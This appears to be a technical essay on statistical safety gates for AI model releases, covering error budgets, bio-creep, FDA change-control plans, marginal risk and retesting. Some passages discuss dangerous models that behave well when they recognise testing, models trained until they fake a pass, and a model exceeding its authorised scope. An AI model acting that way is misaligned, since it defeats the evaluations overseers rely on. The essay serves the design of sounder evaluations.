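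The proof of the main theorem is short and looks sound. An appendix that extends it to changing overlaps is weaker, because it infers that an infinite sum converges from a bound that grows with the number of gates. Scrivens lists several exceptions to the result:

- The theorem does not cover shares that shrink more slowly than any such power law, such as 1/(k ln²k), although the finite formula still applies.
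- It does not apply if measurements separate safe and unsafe versions perfectly, or if the developer restricts changes beforehand to a set already known to be safe.
- It may not apply when a model's parameters take only discrete values.
- Short series, of perhaps 100 gates or fewer with a generous budget, may get enough benefit anyway.

The last exception matters most here, since at twelve models a year a developer needs more than eight years to reach 100.

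Scrivens's remedy is to replace testing with proof. If a version is safe by a known margin, and a known constant limits how much behaviour can change per unit of change in the parameters, then every version within a certain distance of it is also safe. Such a gate has an m of zero and still accepts small changes. In a fine-tuning run on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, it accepted 79% of steps. But the constant was an estimate, and "safe" meant passing ten adversarial prompts. When Scrivens used 50 prompts, the final model did not pass them all. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also finds that, in the unbounded setting it studies, a gate that accepts only proven improvements misses infinitely many real ones.

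### Letting the tests grow

The theorem assumes that the overlap between safe and unsafe versions stays fixed, or at least that their separation never exceeds some limit. Scrivens argues that a cleverer gate cannot avoid the theorem's result, because it only chooses a different point on the same trade-off curve between m and f. The developer can get a better curve by running more trials.

As with tests of several capabilities at once, the number of clean trials needed grows only logarithmically as m shrinks. In the running example, a tenfold smaller m requires about 56 more clean trials, whether m falls from 1% to 0.1% or from 0.01% to 0.001%. With 50 gates and a budget of 5%, a fixed test of 230 trials lets 60% of acceptable models through. Doubling the test to 460 trials raises this to 98%.

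This also works for an endless series. Under the 6/(π²k²) schedule, gate 1,000 needs 420 clean trials, about five times as many as gate 1. If every gate runs an SPRT with boundaries 1/f and its own share of m, each gate holds at most 10% of acceptable versions, however late it comes. Total risk stays within 5% while the number of accepted good versions grows without limit. That meets both of Scrivens's conditions, and it doesn't contradict the theorem because the tests keep getting longer.

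Reducing m takes more trials when failures are rarer. With rates of 0.1% and 0.5% instead of 1% and 5%, each tenfold reduction in m requires about 574 additional clean trials.

Shared blind spots set a harder limit. Suppose 1% of dangerous models behave perfectly in every test because they recognise that they are being tested. At a nominal m of 1%, the true miss probability is about 2%. Another 56 clean trials lower the nominal figure to 0.1% but the true one only to about 1.1%, and no number of further trials will take it below 1%. In Scrivens's terms, the separation has stopped growing. His result is therefore a poor guide to ordinary statistical error, which a developer can reduce with relatively few extra trials, but a better one to weaknesses that more of the same testing cannot fix.

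### Many developers deciding separately

A careful developer controls only its own gates, and if several developers can each release a model with the same dangerous ability, a mistaken release by any one of them makes that ability available. Five developers who test independently with an m of 5% have a 22.6% chance of at least one such release. This is the same as the false alarm figure for one model at five gates, because a single error decides the outcome in both cases.

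Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each of several agents estimates the value of an action and acts if the estimate is positive. Even though the estimates are unbiased and every agent wants the common good, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action is taken. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

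*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI development, where the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. If five developers all have an m of 1%, the chance of a dangerous release is 4.9%. If one of them has an m of 20%, the chance rises to 23%, and extra care by the other four can barely reduce it.

One response is for all five developers to adopt a stricter threshold. Each could cut m from 1% to 0.2% by requiring 39 more clean trials in the running example, which would return the joint miss probability to about 1%. Bostrom and colleagues also consider sharing information, deferring to existing institutions and taking a majority vote. If five independent developers each have an m of 5% and an f of 10%, a majority would approve a dangerous model only 0.12% of the time and reject an acceptable one 0.9% of the time. Both errors fall because no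 developer can decide alone. The improvement largely disappears if all five rely on the same benchmarks and share a blind spot.

Such agreements have a precedent in biology. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until attendees at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that a general rule against acting alone might have done harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh the costs in most areas, since conformity and punishment already discourage it. The essay makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, but describes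 well-meaning people who act alone as a minor factor there and favors arguments about specific harms.

That preference is reasonable, and a gate can satisfy it. Developers who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can often pool their trials, which addresses the specific harm without asking anyone to defer to the majority. If five developers each have 60 independent trials on the same model, they can pool 300 and make a much better decision than any of them could alone.

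## Approving a series of versions without gradual decline

The error budgets in the previous section assume that every version must meet the same standard. A developer may instead test whether a new version is at least nearly as safe as an older one. The result depends on which older version the developer chooses, and with a poor choice, a series of correct decisions can lead to a dangerous release.

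### How small losses add up

No finite test can show that two versions are exactly equally safe, so the developer must decide how much worse a new version may be and still pass. Statisticians call this permitted loss the non-inferiority margin. The term comes from drug trials that test whether a new drug works nearly as well as an established one.

Suppose the margin is two percentage points and the developer compares each version with the one before it. If the original behaves safely in 99% of trials, the first update can pass at 97%, the second at 95% and the tenth at 79%. In the running example, a failure rate of 5% is dangerous, so the developer should have rejected the second update. Every approval followed the rule correctly, so a lower m or a smaller miss budget would not have prevented the decline.

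This gradual deterioration is known as bio-creep. Thomas Fleming, who helped devise the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, discussed it in a 2008 article on non-inferiority trials.

The worst case, a loss of twenty points, is unlikely because a well-designed test will rarely pass a version that has lost the full margin. For versions that behave safely about 90% of the time, a test needs about 3,900 trials of each version to pass an equally good version 90% of the time and a version two points worse only 5% of the time. The same test passes a version one point worse about 43% of the time. A developer that kept proposing versions one point worse than the last approved one would get ten approved in about 23 attempts and lose ten points.

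### Three possible yardsticks

The developer can compare a new version with the first approved version, the latest one or all earlier ones. These rules differ most clearly after a period of improvement. In the table below, the original behaved safely in 80% of trials and the fifth update in 90%. The entries show the rates for later updates if each declines as far as the rule permits, with a margin of two percentage points.

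| Update | Compared with the first version | Compared with the latest version | Compared with all earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| 8 | 78% | 84% | 88% |
| 10 | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| 15 | 78% | 70% | 88% |

Comparing each update with the first version sets a fixed floor, but the developer can lose everything gained since then. Comparing it with the latest version protects recent gains for a while, but small declines can add up without limit. Comparing it with all earlier versions keeps every update within two points of the best one so far.

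An absolute limit, such as the 5% failure rate in the running example, also stays fixed. But it represents the same level of performance only while the test stays the same, and a developer may need harder scenarios as models improve. A model that fails 3% of new scenarios could be better or worse than one that failed 1% of the old ones. The developer can find out by testing earlier versions on the new scenarios, if those versions still work.

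### The approval policy of Feng, Emerson and Simon

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this choice for diagnostic software. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. That year it proposed letting manufacturers update their software under rules agreed beforehand, but did not specify the rules. Feng and colleagues set out to design them, assuming that a manufacturer might propose any change, including a harmful one.

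The two main measures of the software's performance are sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and does not lower the other by more than the allowed margin.

This rule allows useful trade-offs but also bio-creep, even when every update improves something. With a margin of five points, one update can lose four points of sensitivity and gain one of specificity, and the next can do the reverse. Each update is acceptable against its predecessor, but together they leave the software three points worse on both measures. GPT-6.1 Astra involved a similar trade-off, as it was more capable but worse at respecting limits.

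Feng and colleagues therefore call an approval bad if the update is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved before it. They limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, for example to 0.2 in a window of 15 time points. The probability of at least one bad approval can't exceed the expected number, so in this example it is at most 20% in any window.

They combine three methods to enforce this limit. The first is the group-sequential test, which has planned interim looks. The manufacturer proposes one version at each time point, and the policy tests it on newly collected patient data until it passes or reaches its maximum waiting time.

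In the second method, the policy compares the new version with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison the new version fails. Each comparison can use the full permitted error, rather than a share of it. This is because a bad version is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier version, and it must pass that comparison to be approved. If it has at most a 1% chance of passing there, it has at most a 1% chance of approval, however many other comparisons there are. The policy also compares the new version with versions still under test, because one of them may be approved in the meantime.

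### Alpha-investing and why the money runs out

The third method, alpha-investing, determines how much error each test may use. Foster and Stine proposed it in 2008. As in the previous section, each test uses up some of the permitted error, and the tester can regain some of it.

The policy described so far gives the tester 20% at the start to divide among tests, and each test's share becomes available again once that test has left the window. Divided evenly, this allows roughly 1.3% per version.

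An infinitely long window would give the strongest guarantee, but the tester would never recover any of the error budget it had used. If it always used half of the remaining budget, it would allow 10% for the first version, 5% for the second and 0.02% for the tenth. Good versions would then rarely pass unless the tests kept getting larger, as with the shrinking shares in the previous section. This problem is known as "alpha-death".

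A finite window avoids alpha-death but gives a weaker guarantee over the whole series. Two hundred proposals fill about 13 windows, so a limit of 0.2 bad approvals per window permits up to 2.7 in total. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without large sacrifices in performance. They suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years, while the automatic policy handles the updates in between.

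They also propose a policy that rewards progress. An approved version becomes a benchmark if tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark on at least one measure and no worse on the other. Each new benchmark in the window raises the limit on bad approvals by another 0.2. The policy counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could collect any number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

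The second policy makes sense for software when average performance matters most. It is hard to justify at an AI gate, because it would let a developer that had just made its model safer take more risk with the next one.

### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated these policies and several simpler ones, with a margin of five points on both measures and 50 runs of each simulation. In the first simulation, the manufacturer's proposals got steadily worse over 200 time points. Each proposal lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that declined alternated from one proposal to the next. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for the first 15 of 100 time points, then alternated between ten time points of decline and ten of improvement.

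| Policy | Worsening: versions approved | Worsening: final sensitivity | Up and down: versions approved | Up and down: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 1.0 | 78.8% | 1.0 | 69.7% |
| Compare with the first version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| Compare with all, limit bad approvals | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

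(Averages over the 50 runs. The number of versions includes the original.)

When the proposals got steadily worse, comparing each one with the latest version led to about nine approved updates. Sensitivity fell by 7.3 points, exceeding the five-point margin, and specificity fell by 6.8. At its worst, this policy averaged 1.2 bad approvals within a single window.

Comparison with the first version prevented most of that decline but did poorly in the second simulation. By the fifteenth time point, the proposals had improved so much that even a much worse version compared well with the original. The policy approved 43 versions and ended five points below the controlled policy.

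Only the controlled policies did well in both simulations, and neither policy made a bad approval in any of the 100 runs. They may be stricter than necessary, since their limit would have allowed some bad approvals.

That strictness delays good updates. Two more simulations measured the delay with proposals that mostly improved. In one, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing set of data over 40 time points. In the other, every proposal over 20 time points was four points better than the version in use. The table gives the average sensitivity of the approved version over the whole period.

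| Policy | Retraining on more data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything at once | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the latest version | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Compare with all, limit bad approvals | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| Keep the original | 57.4% | 68.2% |

Every policy that allowed updates ended with almost the same sensitivity, so the loss came from waiting for approval. (The paper's text mentions a four-point gap between two of the final versions in the second case, but its results table shows none.) With retraining, most of the loss came from testing at all. Comparison with the latest version was already 8.2 points below immediate approval, and limiting bad approvals lowered the result by only another 1.5 points. With large improvements, testing and limiting bad approvals caused about equal losses.

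Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies prevent bio-creep without a substantial loss of good updates. That seems fair when their policies are compared with the other testing policies. But delay can do harm, because an update that fixes a safety problem protects nobody until it is approved.

### When conditions change

All these results assume that the patients and the data stay the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated performance that rose and fell over time. Their policy still worked when the ranking of the versions stayed the same, but it failed when the ranking kept changing, because a version that was worse on average could look better for long enough to be approved. Final sensitivity was then 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original. Those figures depend on where in the cycle the simulation ended. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2%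 for the original.

AI developers should expect such changes. If users start giving a model tasks that last days, a ranking based on tasks that last minutes may no longer hold. Comparing the new version with more old versions doesn't help if all the comparisons use outdated tasks.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, presents a method that runs a family of approval policies, from cautious to optimistic, instead of fixing one in advance. The method gives each policy a weight and, after each batch of data, shifts weight away from the policies that led to larger losses. It can also approve versions partially by averaging their predictions.

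The most important addition is the option to abstain, which means making no prediction and accepting a fixed loss. If a wrong prediction has a loss of up to 1, abstaining has a loss of 0.2 and the margin is 0.05, the method keeps the average loss at or below 0.25. It can safely try optimistic policies because it can always abstain. In simulations and on real data, it learned to abstain more when performance often dropped and to approve updates quickly when conditions were stable.

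This guarantee requires that conditions change by no more than a known amount at each step. The method also needs the correct answer for every case it monitors. It limits only the average loss, so a model that performed well for years and then caused one disaster could stay within the limit. The method therefore seems better suited to routine errors than to the dangers that most AI gates exist to prevent.

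### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA has since turned its 2019 proposal into guidance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future updates along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

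The FDA reissued its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025 and still asks for the same three parts. The guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). In a separate draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), the FDA proposes a policy for medical devices more generally.

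The 2024 edition recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This is safer than using either one alone, but in the earlier example, where the fifth update had reached 90%, the device could still fall back to 78%, two points at a time. An appendix to the guidance goes further and includes a question about how the manufacturer will evaluate performance against "previously validated versions, including the original version". If the manufacturer takes this to mean every earlier version, the lowest acceptable performance rises to 88%.

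In the same edition, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the cumulative impact of all their changes and explain how they will prevent a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, from causing an unacceptable loss in another. These recommendations address the two main causes of bio-creep, but they are not binding, and the manufacturer proposes its own statistical tests and acceptance criteria. How much protection a plan gives therefore depends on the margins and error limits that the FDA accepts in its review.

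Another rule limits which version of a device competing products can be compared with. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan, so a competitor can't benefit from a decline in the predicate. The modified version can also serve as a predicate, but only after the FDA has reviewed and cleared it through a new application.

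### Judging a model by the risk it adds

An AI developer could also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that of the models already on the market. If a company's safety framework allows this, bio-creep can spread from one developer's versions to the whole industry.

Suppose the most dangerous model on the market gives an attacker a 1% chance of carrying out some attack, and each new model is allowed to raise this by up to two points. One company releases a model at 3%, a competitor releases one at 5%, and after ten releases the figure is 21%, even though each release added only two points.

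A marginal-risk clause, which compares a new model with the most dangerous one on the market, is in one respect worse than a comparison with the developer's own latest version. The comparison with the latest version becomes stricter again whenever a new version is safer. Under a marginal-risk clause, the most dangerous model remains the standard until its developer withdraws it, which is impossible once people have downloaded its weights. A single careless release can therefore loosen the standard for every developer with such a clause.

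There is still a serious argument for assessing marginal risk. If attackers can already get an ability from one model, holding back a second model with the same ability prevents little harm. It also deprives ordinary users of a useful product and may send them to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The argument is strongest when the two models are close substitutes and nobody can withdraw the first one.

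This argument is weaker when each model is slightly more capable than the last, because the small increases add up. It also fails for damage a model causes by its own misbehaviour. If a model exceeds its authorised scope and damages a customer's network, the customer is harmed just as much even if another company's model does the same elsewhere.

A developer can keep the useful part of the argument and limit the drift by measuring added risk from a fixed date and capping the total. If the risk starts at 1% and the cap is two percentage points, a model with a 3% risk uses the whole allowance. Later models must then stay at or below 3%, whatever competitors release.

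This also has a drawback. If a competitor releases a model at 10%, the developer would still have to withhold its own model at 5%, even though doing so might prevent little harm. The developer could reasonably make an exception, but it should record the exception as a change of standard. Otherwise the model at 5% will appear to have passed, and the next version will be compared with it.

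## Testing again after a model has failed

A developer that has spent months on a model rarely stops after one failed test. It can run the test again on the same model, discard the model and train another, or train the model against the test until it passes. Each can eventually produce a pass, but the passes are not equally good evidence that the model is safe.

### Running the same test again

Suppose a test has an m of 10%, and the developer reruns it after every failure and releases the model at the first pass. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model gets through within k attempts with probability

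1 − (1 − m)^k,

which is 19% for two attempts and 41% for five. Reruns on the same prompts are partly correlated, so the real increase may be smaller. The practice also almost eliminates false alarms. If f is 10% as well, an acceptable model has only a one in 100,000 chance of failing five times in a row.

Repeating a test does no harm if the developer fixes the rule beforehand and counts every run. If the developer always runs the test three times and releases the model on two or more passes, the rates of wrongly releasing and wrongly rejecting a model both fall from 10% to 2.8%.

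The developer can also pool the results of both runs. In the running example (1% acceptable, 5% dangerous, f of 10%, m of 1%), suppose a model fails five times in 230 trials, which is a hold, and then four times in another 230, which alone would be a pass. Nine failures in 460 trials are 61 times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. The e-process requires a factor of 100, so the model needs 12 more trials without a failure. If the first run had produced ten failures instead of five, the combined results would be 63 times as probable from a dangerous model as from an acceptable one. A developer that counted only the second run would release the model in both cases.

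Sometimes a run is invalid, for example because the sandbox was broken. The developer can discard such a run without raising m, but only if it would have discarded a pass for the same reason. A team that looks for configuration errors only after failures is in effect rerunning the test until the model passes.

### Training another model, or training against the test

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, compares the other two responses in a thought experiment. A developer has a list of ideas for training a model, and 90% of them produce a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If misaligned models count as dangerous, m and f are both 10%.

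Suppose the developer saves the test for the end of training, discards any model that fails, and tries another idea from the list. Out of 1,000 candidates, 900 are dangerous and 100 are acceptable, and 90 of each group pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore dangerous, compared with 90% of all candidates. It takes 5.6 candidates on average to get a pass, but the number discarded doesn't affect the chance that the passing model is dangerous, because every candidate is a new random draw.

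Now suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that any misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes. Training would then probably turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment, and about 90% of the models that pass would be dangerous. MacDermott presents this as a judgement about how training works, whereas the 50% figure follows from the assumptions.

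The post illustrates the difference with an analogy in which two people each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and both test for this by asking for the translation of one sentence. One asks passers-by without warning and finds someone who speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to claim the money may have just looked up the translation.

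Training against the test may also weaken it only partly. If the share of dangerous candidates that pass rises from a tenth to half, and nothing else changes, 83% of the models that pass are dangerous. The table compares the responses for 1,000 candidates.

| Response | Dangerous models that pass | Acceptable models that pass | Share of passing models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each candidate once | 90 | 90 | 50% |
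| Test each up to five times, accept any pass | 369 | 100 | 79% |
| Train against the test, which weakens it partly | 450 | 90 | 83% |
| Train against the test until every model passes | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A 50% share of dangerous models among those that pass would still be far too high for a release, and a better test would reduce it. With m of 1% and f of 10%, as in the running example, only 9% of passing models would be dangerous. Two tests of MacDermott's quality would lower the share to 10% if their errors were independent. MacDermott also accepts that the method achieves little if good candidates are very rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are aligned and are only twice as likely to pass as the rest, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

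### When the candidates fail together

One commenter on the post objected that the success of different training ideas is correlated, because many will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. This undermines the claim that the number of discarded models doesn't matter.

For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that every candidate is dangerous and a 20% chance that half are acceptable. The average share of acceptable candidates is still 10%, and the test still errs 10% of the time either way.

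| Candidates that failed before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 5 | 94% |

Each failure makes it more likely that none of the developer's methods work, and that the eventual pass is a miss. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post replying to MacDermott, also argues that each failure should lower the developer's estimate of how many candidates are acceptable, unless the developer already knows the base rate. A developer should therefore trust a pass on the sixth candidate, after five failures, much less than a pass on the first.

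The reply also disputes that training against a test is always a mistake. The odds that a passing model is acceptable are the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of the acceptable models' pass rate to the dangerous models' pass rate. In MacDermott's example that is 1/9 × 90%/10%, which gives even odds. If training against the test lets half of the dangerous candidates pass, the ratio falls from 9 to 1.8. Training can still restore even odds if it raises the share of acceptable models from 10% to about 36%.

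According to the reply, this is possible, especially if the training starts early, before the model's values have settled and before it is capable enough to fake a pass. If each run costs, say, $10 billion, a developer may be able to afford only a few discarded runs. The reply recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to identify bad training methods, rather than simply drawing again from the same list.

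The two posts disagree more about training than about gates. The reply accepts that a developer who wants to measure alignment should keep the test out of the training objective. The developer can train against some tests if that improves the model, but should base the release decision on other tests.

### Why reused test cases lose value

Most retesting falls between random redrawing and training against the test. The developer studies the failures, changes the model and runs the same cases again. OpenAI did roughly this when it replayed some of its long-horizon model's failures. Success is evidence that the repair worked on those cases, but weaker evidence that it will work in situations nobody has seen.

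A Redwood Research post written with Westover and Khandelwal describes a similar limit in reinforcement learning, where a reward model scores a system's answers during training. Training against any one reward model works only up to a point because the system eventually finds flaws in that model, so researchers restrict the number of training steps.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect with pure noise. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every case at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the cases for training and set the other half aside for checking, as a holdout. A simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and exceeded a small threshold, then combined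 the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout but about 50% on fresh data, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

Reuse has harmed ordinary benchmarks less than this experiment suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews work in which researchers built new versions of heavily used test sets. Accuracy fell noticeably on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over, so overfitting was probably not the main cause of the fall. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) discusses one explanation for the limited overfitting, which is that models trained on the same benchmark make very similar predictions, and this leaves less room to overfit to its peculiarities.

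These findings are more reassuring for rankings than for release decisions. If every model loses three points on new cases, their ranking stays the same, but a model that appeared to fail 3% of the time may exceed a 5% limit. That is a problem for the developer whether or not overfitting caused the loss.

### Fresh cases and limited feedback

The simplest remedy is to judge every new attempt on cases that the development team has never seen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a test set private and regularly adding new examples. The old failures are still useful for checking repairs, but they shouldn't count towards the trials that keep m at its target.

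New cases can be expensive, particularly when experts have to build whole simulated environments. An evaluator who reveals very little about the results can safely reuse a secret set. Suppose the evaluator reports only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. A team then reaches a fifth attempt only after four failures, so it would submit the same fifth model whichever cases were in the set. The probability of passing a dangerous model in five attempts is therefore at most 5m, the same bound as for five fresh sets.

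The bound grows quickly as feedback becomes more detailed. If the evaluator also distinguishes narrow failures from clear ones, there are 16 possible histories before the fifth attempt, and the bound for all five attempts becomes (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16)m, or 31m. In the running example, a single attempt needs 112 clean trials to keep the bound at 1%. Five attempts need 151 each if the team learns only the verdict, and 195 each if it also learns whether a failure was narrow or clear. Dwork and colleagues prove that, in general, k bits of information about a test set can raise the error probability by a factor of at most 2^k. Transcripts of failed trials contain so many bits that the bound is useless if the team reads them.

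However, engineers need transcripts to repair a model. The evaluator can give them the full results from one set of cases and base the release decision on a different set.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, which gives more informative answers. It works as follows:

- The analyst asks for a score, such as a model's accuracy, and Thresholdout calculates it on both the training data and the holdout.
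- If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which tells the analyst only that the scores agree.
- If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. But the experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. By the paper's formula, answering 100 queries to within four percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of five, would take about 43 million holdout cases. The authors did not intend those settings for direct use, so an AI evaluator could use the method but would not get the guarantee at any realistic sample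 size.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their algorithm, also called the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so a team can't learn from small random differences between submissions. When the number of submissions rises from 10 to 1,000, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow tenfold, while the Ladder's error bound grows by a factor of only about 1.4. In data from a real competition with little overfitting, the Ladder's rankings did not differ significantly from the ordinary ones.

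The Ladder suits development, where a team wants to know whether its latest version is the best so far. Its protection weakens when several teams share one test set and each has its own scoreboard. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Reporting scores on several criteria creates another difficulty, and safety evaluations usually have many criteria. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that, over part of the range it studies, the penalty for adaptive reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. In controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks, richer feedback led to larger gaps between leaderboard and held-out scores, and to more false winners, models that came first on the test set but not on held-out data. An evaluator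 with ten safety criteria should therefore be wary of publishing all ten scores after every attempt.

### BRIDGE

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, that candidate's score usually overstates how good it is, because luck tends to have contributed to the score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses it for language-model benchmarks. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) studies the consequences for model updates. A false improvement is an accepted update that does no better than the current model on data that played no part in the decision.

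BRIDGE normally has 1,800 labelled cases for each decision and divides them into three parts. It chooses the best candidate update on two parts, compares it with the current model on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used for the comparison. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain could vary by chance. It accepts an update only if the fifth percentile of the resampled gains exceeds half a percentage point.

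Across five collections of data, a rule that accepted any apparent gain had a false-improvement rate of 12.5% to 25.6% among accepted updates. BRIDGE reduced this to between 0% and 1.7%. Sunaryono also tested the components separately, with these results on two of the collections:

| Rule | 11 new datasets | Synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any apparent gain | 19.1% | 20.7% |
| Separate data for choosing and judging | 10.8% | 12.1% |
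| Margin only | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Fifth percentile above zero | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Fifth percentile above the margin, same data | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| All three components (BRIDGE) | 1.1% | 1.7% |

With separate data alone, the rate was still 7% to 19% across the five collections, so most of the reduction came from requiring a clear gain. This is plausible because small gains were the least reliable. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those with a gain above two points.

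This strictness also made BRIDGE reject good updates. It kept only 34% to 80% of the updates that the simple rule accepted and that truly gained more than half a point. Reserving a fixed part of the data for judging gave similarly low false-improvement rates but accepted fewer updates than BRIDGE, because BRIDGE uses all the data for both purposes.

BRIDGE is a single-author preprint on conventional prediction models for tabular data, and Sunaryono leaves large AI models to future work. A false improvement is also a much milder error than a miss, since it includes harmless updates that bring no benefit. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate m at an AI gate, although the design would apply there.

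The medical part of the study is a retest. An earlier run on the same 12 tasks failed one of Sunaryono's criteria, and the later run used a different main measure and new random seeds. Sunaryono discloses this and calls the result a retest rather than an independent confirmation.

### What to record

Models that recognise tests, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may have done in AISI's simulations, break the assumption behind every figure here. A retest record should therefore include any signs of such recognition, along with:

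- every attempt, including failed and invalid ones, and the reason for each retest
- the maximum number of attempts and the share of m for each, both fixed before the first
- what changed between attempts, and whether training used the test or anything derived from it
- which cases were new, and whether the team had seen verdicts, scores or transcripts from the old ones
- how many candidates the developer discarded, and which training methods had produced them

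A short entry could record most of this: "This is the third of at most five attempts. Two earlier candidates, both from the same training method, were discarded. This candidate comes from a new training run, and the test was not used in training. The secret cases were reused, with only verdicts reported. This attempt has 151 clean trials and an m of 0.2%."

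## Deciding whether more evidence is worth the delay

Larger samples, fresh cases and retests all take time, and customers go without a useful model while the developer waits. Limits on f and m don't determine how long to wait, because they leave out the harm from delay and the size of the harm from each mistake. Decision theory measures both as losses on one scale. The developer should collect more evidence if the better decision it allows is expected to reduce losses by more than the delay adds.

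Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 1,000 units of harm, never releasing an acceptable one does 50, and each week of testing does 2. One week's test, used alone, misses 20% of dangerous models (m = 20%) and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones (f = 10%).

If the developer decides now, releasing the model has an expected loss of 100 (10% of 1,000) and holding it has an expected loss of 45 (90% of 50), so the developer should hold it. The next table splits these two losses by what a week-long test would find.

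| Result of the test | Probability | Contribution to loss if released | Contribution to loss if held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83% | 20 | 40.5 |
| Failed | 17% | 80 | 4.5 |
| Total | 100% | 100 | 45 |

A developer that tests first can release the model after a clean result and hold it after a failed one. Its expected loss is then 20 + 4.5 = 24.5, or 26.5 including the week's delay. The information is worth 45 − 24.5 = 20.5, and the delay adds a loss of only 2.

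### Good's theorem

The table also shows why free evidence can't make the expected result worse. Picking the smaller loss in each row and adding them up can never give more than the total of a single column. In symbols, if L(j, k) is the contribution to the loss from action j when the test has result k, then

Σₖ minⱼ L(j, k) ≤ minⱼ Σₖ L(j, k).

The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, using utility instead of loss. The two sides are equal only if the same action is best whatever the result, in which case the evidence could not change the decision.

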